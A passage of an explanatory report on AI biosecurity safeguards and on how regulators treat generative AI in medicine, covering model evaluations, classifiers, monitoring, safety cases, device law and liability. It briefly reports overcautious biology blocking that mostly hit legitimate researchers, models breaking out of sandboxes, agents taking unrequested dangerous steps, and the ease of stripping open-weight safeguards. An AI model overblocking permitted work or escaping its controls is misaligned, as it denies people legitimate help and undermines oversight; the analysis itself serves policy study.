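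Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on two stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours without it. That is weak evidence of uplift, because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Mowshowitz agrees that the model didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have crossed it.

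These are largely self-assessments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside reading of the public evidence on the previous version, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. It objects that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of this finding before release. A company that wants to sell a model has an interest in the answer, so the lack of an outside check matters more when the judgement is close.

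OpenAI's counterpart to CB-1 is the High level of its Preparedness Framework, which concerns helping novices create known threats. In a June 2025 post reproduced in *chat gpt* (sunilm10, 2025), OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, and that the barrier of access to laboratories and sensitive materials is "not absolute". As a precaution, it began treating models as High the following month. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating (OpenAI, 2026) is for cybersecurity.

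The novice trial is consistent with these ratings, because a developer that treats a model as CB-1 or High is deciding which protections to apply under uncertainty. The developer has not necessarily measured any uplift in a laboratory.

### Safeguards for a research assistant

#### Refusal and verified access

Developers can train a model to refuse requests and use classifiers to block those it would have answered. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but its classifiers block most biology research tasks and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards. Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for it through a verification programme, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos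 5.2* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have trusted-access programmes.

Verification can confirm who someone is and where they work, but it is less useful for determining what they intend. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". By Anthropic's account, then, some users of concern have real credentials.

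#### Monitoring

Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation for signs of harm after it replies. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports company figures for Fable 5 showing that the system catches 94% of the high-priority conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Most flags will be false alarms, as with a medical test for a rare disease. If 100 of every 10 million conversations were dangerous (an invented figure), the system would flag 94 of them along with about 100,000 harmless ones. It is useful as a first filter, but someone or something has to sort the flags. The 94% also doesn't count conversations that both systems miss.

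Safeguards also have to be switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report.

#### DNA synthesis and physical experiments

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. RAND treats this screening as a layer of defence separate from controls on models, alongside detection of misuse and the ability to respond to an attack and trace it. Screening works whichever model, if any, the customer used. It works less well if some suppliers don't screen, or if a new design doesn't resemble any known dangerous sequence.

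The last control is human approval of physical experiments. Co-Scientist and Robin depended on people for every experiment, but that could change if developers connect such systems to automated laboratories. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has bought biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to make something dangerous. The article's greater concern is that an agent with a broad, legitimate goal, outside tools and weak oversight might take a dangerous step that nobody asked for.

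Approval would work best if the software were technically unable to act without it. The agent could draft a protocol and a list of materials, but it could not order anything or start equipment until a named scientist had signed off on both the protocol and the list. Any later change would need a new signature. Like a doctor who reviews an AI's prescriptions, the scientist would need enough time and expertise to refuse.

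This also guards against accidents, which the research organisation GovAI considers a neglected risk in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*. GovAI expects AI to lead to more ambitious experiments by hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories who mean no harm but have weak safety procedures. However, the user's approval does not protect against a user who means harm, so experiments with dangerous material also need approval from a second person or a committee.

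### What the safeguards cost researchers

The best available evidence that Anthropic's biology restrictions hindered legitimate use is how far the company has since loosened them. When Fable 5 came out in June, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to an older model. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Blocks fell by about another 40% in Fable 5.2 compared with the previous version.

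If nothing changed in between, every 100 blocks at launch would have fallen to 15 in August and nine in November. Anthropic says the latest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. If that is right, and the August cut removed mostly false alarms as intended, around nine in ten of the original blocks affected people doing nothing dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* similarly claims safer handling of harmful requests and fewer needless refusals, but this too comes from the developer's own testing.

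Counts of blocks don't measure lost research. Some blocked users got an adequate answer from the older model, while others may have given up on a project without appearing in any figure. The remaining restrictions most affect virologists and toxicologists, who do much of the work on vaccines and antidotes. Verified access should help them, but a small laboratory may find applying harder than a drug company would. Researchers could measure how much research is lost by giving matched teams the same harmless project, half with Fable and half with Mythos, and comparing the results.

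### Restricted or open access

The case for restriction rests on how bad the worst outcome would be. Suppose a pandemic would kill ten million people. A restriction that lowers its probability by one in 100,000 saves 100 lives on average, which could justify considerable inconvenience. One that lowers it by one in 100 million saves a tenth of a life on average, and would not be worth delaying a useful drug by even a few weeks. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the novice trial can't settle it. Restrictions have the advantage that a company can relax them later, as Anthropic did.

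People who favour open access point out that nearly all users are harmless and that defenders need good models too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that using AI to expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats it poses. This is a good argument for getting models to defenders, but that doesn't require giving them to everyone. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a UK lab with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments. The lab will work on early detection and vaccines using trusted access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

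Restrictions on hosted models may not keep capable systems from people who want to misuse them. Guerra's team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability. Removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Specialised biology models are another gap in these restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI-designed genomes to make 16 working viruses that kill bacteria, and notes that relatively lightweight models can do such design.

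If open models are that close, blocking a virologist's question on a hosted model delays her work and barely slows a determined attacker. But the same finding is a reason for more caution about releasing the next open-weight model, because its developer can't take it back or add safeguards afterwards. Open weights do benefit science, because a laboratory can inspect a model, adapt it and keep its data in-house. A sensible test before each release would be to remove the model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and measure what it adds to the models already available.

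## Evidence and controls required for deployment

Assurance is a justified claim that a specific system is acceptably safe for a specific use, population and setting. "AMIE is safe" is too vague because it doesn't specify the version, task or patients. A study at one Boston clinic of 98 adults who had computers can support a claim about similar adults at that clinic, but it provides much less support for using the same software with housebound people in their eighties.

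### A safety case for an AI that takes histories

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power argue for a claim like this in a safety case. Suppose the retired joiner's clinic wants an AI to interview patients before their appointments. The claim might be that version 3.1 of the system can take histories by text from English-speaking adults in the two days before a non-urgent appointment, without causing more serious harm than the clinic's usual booking process. The claim would hold only if the doctor who reads the summary also sees the patient.

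| Hazard | Control | Evidence so far | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has an emergency | Fixed screening questions come first, and a worrying answer stops the chat and alerts a nurse | Tests with actors only, since no emergency arose in AMIE's clinic study | Patients may describe danger in unexpected words |
| The AI omits an important question | The doctor repeats a few questions, including one about medicines | Most corrections in AMIE's clinic study concerned omissions | The doctor may assume the AI has already asked |
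| The summary contains an invented finding | Each finding links to the patient's own words | g-AMIE's overseers consistently corrected invented details | A busy doctor may not open the link |
| A suggested diagnosis frightens the patient | Only the doctor sees suggestions | A clinician reported one such case in Boston | Patients may ask the AI directly |
| The supplier changes the model | The contract fixes the version | Software logs | The supplier may retire that version |

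The claim about emergencies is the hardest to support. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, the clinic would need to see it catch about 60 in a row. If one interview in 200 involves an emergency, that would take about 12,000 interviews. The clinic can't wait for that many before it starts using the system, so it has to rely on emergencies simulated by actors and on a control that works even when the language model fails. The fixed questions provide such a control because ordinary software can ask them and act on the answers.

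UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has a similar control, according to documents released with its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025). If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This must cause some unnecessary calls to doctors, but the software never has to judge whether an unfamiliar symptom is harmless.

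The clinic should also decide in advance when it will withdraw the system. It might stop using it the same day if the system misses an emergency that the screening questions should have caught, if no nurse is free to answer alerts, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. It should stop using it if audits show that doctors no longer read the summaries, because the original claim depends on doctors reading them.

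### How intended use decides regulation

Whether medical-device law applies to a product depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users, patients and setting for which the maker offers it. A general consumer chatbot to which the joiner describes his cough is usually not a medical device, because its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis. If a company builds the same model into an app and sells the app to clinics to diagnose coughs, the app probably is a medical device.

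US regulators can judge what a company intends a product to do from its labels, instructions and advertising, and from how it is designed and sold. This is harder with a system that will discuss anything. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is examining how a conversation can move from giving information to directing a patient's actions, and whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice any less directive. The disclaimer probably makes little difference to a patient who has no appointment and wants to know whether to take another tablet.

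As a result, the AI tools used with the least supervision can also be the least regulated. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers these chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

### The United States

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

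1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as continuous heart readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

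A tool that advises patients fails the third criterion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers.

The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria in January 2026. Software that gives a single diagnosis or treatment, instead of a list of options, still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules.

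Small changes in a product's use can move it in or out of regulation. In one of Faruq and Deoras's examples, the FDA would not actively oversee software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted events in the next 24 hours, it would be a device under active oversight, because a doctor under time pressure can't properly review the basis for the prediction.

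Under these criteria, a version of MAI-DxO that uses text to give doctors a ranked list of diagnoses for non-urgent patients might need no FDA review. The same system in an emergency room would probably fail the fourth criterion. A co-clinician that examines patients by video would probably fail the first, because the FDA counts images acquired for a medical purpose as medical images.

The history-taking AI talks to patients, so it doesn't fit the exemption well. If it only collected answers for the doctor, its maker might argue that it wasn't a device. But when it tells a patient to call an ambulance, it is giving urgent medical advice to someone who isn't a professional. Its most important safety feature may therefore bring it under regulation, which gives developers a reason to leave the feature out. The FDA could remove that incentive by treating a failure to warn of an emergency as part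 of the product's risk, whether or not the developer promises a warning.

The fourth criterion also assumes that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Evidence on automation bias has weakened that assumption. The FDA recognises the problem and asks for plain-language descriptions of how developers built and validated the software. These may help a doctor decide how far to trust the software in general, but they won't help her spot a specific omission, such as its failure to ask about nitrofurantoin.

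The four criteria are set by statute and legally binding. The January document explains the FDA's current thinking, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that such guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the document without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. According to the law firm Covington (2026), some critics of the previous version argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote.

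#### Proposals for generative AI

The August paper has even less legal force. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as a framework for dialogue rather than draft guidance. The FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A health score would be near the bottom of the scale and software that prescribes medicine near the top.

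The FDA also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, with structured tests of knowledge and reasoning followed by confirmation in clinical use. It reasons that nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet. But a doctor's exam results predict her performance partly because she has also spent years on wards under supervision. Exam scores have been poor predictors of safety for language models, so most of the evidence of safety would have to come from clinical use. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that this approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

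*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, says the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to makers of medical software. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government designates to check products.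 The maker must also supply clinical evidence and keep collecting it after the product goes on sale.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that the 2026 agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, confirmed that AI-enabled medical devices are high-risk, settling a long-running question. In practice, the high-risk category covers devices that must be assessed by a notified body. Their makers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design for effective human oversight. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its use.

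The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed most of these duties. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows the date for AI in medical devices moving from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. The AI Act's list of those fields includes the triage of emergency patients, so the December 2027 date could apply to some medical software.

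The device industry objects to complying with two sets of rules for the same product. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not, and argues for a single route through device law. The complaint is fair where the two laws require the same document in different formats. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus partly addresses this by letting the European Commission limit the AI Act's application where other product law contains equivalent requirements, and by requiring it to ask for technical standards that cover both. But avoiding duplication doesn't require dropping duties that only the AI Act contains.

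### The United Kingdom

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are the main binding law in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland largely follows EU device rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these rules. The 2002 regulations derive from older EU law and put much medical software in Class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance without an outside check. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025.

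The MHRA's AI Airlock is a sandbox in which companies and regulators work through the difficulties of a few real products under supervision. It began in 2024, and its pilot included tools built on language models, which raised the problem of detecting invented output. Taking part does not give a product approval, and the findings are not binding, although they can inform later rules. In 2025 the MHRA also launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

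The National Health Service in England already requires something close to the safety case above. Standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require the maker of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it to each keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. Requiring both makes sense because the maker knows how the software fails, but only the clinic knows whether a nurse is there to answer the alert.

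| | Binding now | Advisory or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal device law, including the four criteria and duties to report incidents | January 2026 guidance, August 2026 discussion paper |
| European Union | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act's high-risk duties, from August 2028 for most AI medical devices |
| Great Britain | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, plus NHS safety standards in England | AI Airlock findings, the commission's advice |

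### Has a regulator authorised a generative diagnostic system?

No generative diagnostic system appears to have FDA authorisation. After the August paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, none of them generative. A few systems that draft X-ray reports have received breakthrough designation, including one announced in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up development and review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

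UpDoc seems to contradict the spokesperson. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June that the FDA had cleared its app, which it describes as the first cleared device with patient-facing language models. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app mentions no language model. Patients can talk to UpDoc, but it calculates insulin doses by rules their doctor has set. The FDA's discussion paper defines a generative device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. The agency may not consider UpDoc's conversational part integral, but even if it does, UpDoc doesn't diagnose anything.

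The clearance also shows how little clinical evidence the law can require. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case another insulin calculator. It submitted usability studies and software tests, but no clinical study. That evidence may be enough for a calculator that follows the doctor's formula, but it would be far too little for a system that diagnoses patients.

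More generally, authorisation does not measure patient benefit. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises an analysis of 1,430 FDA records, of which 76.5% were in radiology and none were in psychiatry. The analysis counted authorisations, not how many hospitals use the devices or whether patients do better.

The EU has gone further. In 2025, the maker of Prof. Valmed, a German language-model tool that supports clinicians' decisions, announced that it had been certified in Class IIb. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced the same class for a2z-Drafter, which detects 182 findings on CT scans and helps with the report. The company doesn't call the software generative, and it may not be, since it outputs a structured list from which the hospital's own system can draft the text. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-founded the company, has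 argued that AI should read some scans without a clinician. But a clinician makes the decision with both products, so neither certificate covers an AI that diagnoses patients on its own.

### When the model changes

A developer can change a generative system by replacing its model, as Google did halfway through AMIE's clinic study, or by editing its prompts, filters or the way it searches for information. Any of these changes can invalidate evidence gathered on the previous version.

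A new version can be better on average and still be dangerous. Suppose the clinic tests both versions on the same 200 acted emergencies, and the old version recognises 190 and the new one 192. If the new version catches eight emergencies that the old one missed but misses six that the old one caught, the overall score doesn't show the six new misses. They might all be asthma attacks, and the nurses, who had learned where the old version failed, wouldn't be looking for them. The clinic should therefore compare the versions case by case.

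In US law, a predetermined change control plan lets a device maker agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what result the test must reach. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new application. A departure from the plan requires a new application if it makes a major change to the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the notified body assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

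UpDoc's plan has six categories of change, such as adding new insulin products, raising the maximum dose a doctor can set and connecting to new glucose sensors. All automated tests must pass, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. None of the categories mentions replacing a language model.

Such a replacement is much harder to plan for, because nobody can list in advance what a new model will do differently. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes a proposal to run the changed device through the original tests and hold it to the original thresholds. This would catch a general decline, but the version that missed six new emergencies would have passed a threshold based on the average. The plan should also set a separate minimum for each kind of emergency.

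The maker may not control the change if another company supplies the model. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential technical files to consult when it reviews a device built on their model. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists these files among the subjects of its 26 questions. The files would help the FDA, but the clinic still needs a contract that guarantees notice of changes and continued access to the old version during testing.

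Under the EU AI Act's transition rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This gives developers an incentive to keep an old model in service to avoid those duties, even if a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

### From silent trial to shutdown

In a silent trial, a system runs on real patients' information but its output doesn't affect their care. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists silent trials among the kinds of evidence the FDA is considering, along with replays of past cases, review by clinicians and clinical studies. A silent trial prevents the AI's list of possible diagnoses from influencing the diagnosis that researchers later score it against, which could happen in AMIE's clinic study.

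A history-taking AI can't be tested entirely silently, because it has to ask the patient questions. The clinic can withhold the AI's summary from the doctor until after the appointment, but the patient might still remember something because the AI asked about it. Someone also has to watch for emergencies during the trial, since it would be unethical to record a description of a heart attack and do nothing.

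Local validation means checking the system on a clinic's own patients before relying on it. A clinic with many Portuguese-speaking patients can't assume that results from English speakers apply to them. The clinic also needs to check, for example, that the system gives the right emergency number and that its summaries reach the right doctor.

The clinic can then release the system in stages. It might start by having a nurse follow every chat live, move to review within an hour once several hundred chats have gone well, and later review only a sample. It should set the conditions for moving on before each stage begins, because staff who have reorganised their day around the system will be reluctant to go back.

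Regulators can stage a release too. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets selected companies sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from use. One of these companies, Limbic, offers therapy through an AI voice agent. Innolitics reports that the results will support a later application. This approach produces evidence faster, but the first patients take a risk that the regulator hasn't fully assessed, so they should know that they are part of a test.

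#### Monitoring and incident reports

Makers of authorised devices must by law report serious incidents. In the EU they usually have 15 days after learning of one, and less time for deaths and serious threats to public health. Incident reporting works best when the failure is obvious. If an AI doesn't ask about a drug that can harm the lungs, and the patient's lungs get worse over two years, probably nobody will connect the two. A clinic can find some of these errors by reviewing a patient's earlier AI transcripts whenever that patient is diagnosed with a serious disease.

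A clinic also has to monitor groups of patients separately, which is hard when a group is small. Suppose 5% of 10,000 interviews are with people who aren't fluent in English, and the AI makes a serious omission in 1% of interviews. The clinic would expect five omissions in that group, or ten if the group's true rate were double. An alarm set at ten omissions would go off by chance about 3% of the time at the lower rate, but would catch the doubled rate only about 54% of the time. Even that assumes the clinic counts every omission, which would require auditors to read all 500 transcripts. The clinic should therefore audit a much larger share of transcripts from small groups than from the rest.

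Shutdown criteria involve a similar tradeoff. Suppose the clinic will accept one serious error per 1,000 interviews.

| Stop after, in 1,000 interviews | Chance of stopping an acceptable system | Chance of missing one that is five times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 serious errors | 8% | 12% |
| 4 serious errors | 2% | 27% |

If the clinic can easily go back to its old booking process, it should choose the lower limit, since a false alarm does little harm. Going back is easier if the staff who did the booking are still there, which is a reason not to dismiss them as soon as the clinic starts using the AI.

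It is less clear who should do all this. Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". Hospitals are responsible for vetting the tools and using them properly. Large academic hospitals can do much of the checking themselves, but a small clinic will probably depend on the vendor's figures. A shared service that audits transcripts for many clinics would help and detect rare errors sooner.

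### Who may be liable

If neither the AI nor the doctor asks the joiner about his medicines, and nitrofurantoin continues to scar his lungs, he could have a claim against the doctor, the clinic or the developer.

In both the US and the UK, he would generally have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the injury. The law is unsettled on how AI changes that standard. A court might find it careless to rely on an AI history without asking about medicines, or might accept the practice once most clinics have adopted it. The doctor could also be held liable for ignoring the AI. If its summary had mentioned nitrofurantoin, the record would show that she had been warned.

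The clinic is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by using the system with patients outside its intended use or by giving doctors no time to read the summaries. A hospital that builds its own history-taking tool from a general-purpose model may take on a manufacturer's legal duties.

A claim against the developer would probably allege that the product was defective. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product for this purpose, and state laws differ. Liability can also depend on how the FDA authorized the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims against makers of devices with full premarket approval. Its earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left much more room for claims over devices the FDA had cleared as equivalent to older ones. A developer whose device went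 through the lighter review may therefore be easier to sue.

The EU has settled more questions about liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A developer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A court can presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law. It is still unclear whether the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied on its own.

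A contract between a developer and a hospital can change who pays for a patient's claim, but it generally can't remove the patient's right to make one. The hospital should read the terms on who pays before it signs, because the developer knows more about how the system fails.

### Drugs proposed by an AI co-scientist

A co-scientist that proposes drugs for laboratory tests isn't a medical device, and nobody needs a drug regulator's permission to use it. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI whose results help the agency decide whether a drug is safe, effective or well made, and explicitly excludes drug discovery.

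Under the draft, a company first states the question and the model's context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence there is. It then assesses the risk from how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. For example, a company might use a model to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug that occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction. If the model alone decides, the risk is high, and the company needs strong evidence that it works for those participants. Finally, the company plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate.

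The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar approach in a non-binding 2024 reflection paper. It considers AI in drug discovery low-risk because a bad idea mostly harms the company. If the AI's results become part of the evidence for a medicine, the company must be able to account for the data and the model. In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA published shared principles for AI in drug development.

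Regulators accept AI-derived evidence for narrow purposes. In 2025, the EMA accepted AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of a fatty liver disease. A pathologist is still responsible for the reading, and the tool measures a trial's result but doesn't replace the trial.

Ordinary clinical trials remain necessary because a drug that works in cells may do little for patients, as happened with binimetinib in leukaemia. US law requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations before a company can market even an approved drug for a new use. Good reasoning by an AI doesn't reduce the need for a trial, since most drugs that enter human trials fail even though scientists had good reasons to expect them to work.

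These rules restrict companies more than doctors. A US doctor can legally prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA hasn't approved, so a patient could receive a drug that a co-scientist suggested without any trial of that use. The main protections are the doctor's judgement, her possible liability and an insurer's refusal to pay.

### The cost of delay

The strictest version of these demands would keep some useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, but the point is valid. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who led the analysis of FDA records, wants honest testing but adds that "delaying something useful has a cost, too".

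The harm from delaying a system that works can be compared with the harm from releasing one that doesn't. Suppose a system that does 100,000 interviews a year would prevent 50 serious harms a year if it works and cause 100 if it doesn't, and a six-month trial would show which is true. Over three years, immediate release is better only if the chance that the system works is above about 92%. At 80%, immediate release would prevent 60 harms on average, and running the trial first would prevent 100.

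This assumes that nobody would notice the harm for three years. If monitoring would reveal it and stop the system within a year, the break-even point falls to 80%. Good monitoring can therefore justify an earlier release, which is the exchange the FDA is considering when it asks whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale. (The figures are invented, and a real trial would rarely give so clear an answer in six months.)

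But accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward works only if the monitoring can detect the harm. It can probably detect wrong insulin doses, because they affect blood sugar within hours. When an AI fails to ask an important question, the harm may take years to appear, so developers should have to provide more evidence before release.
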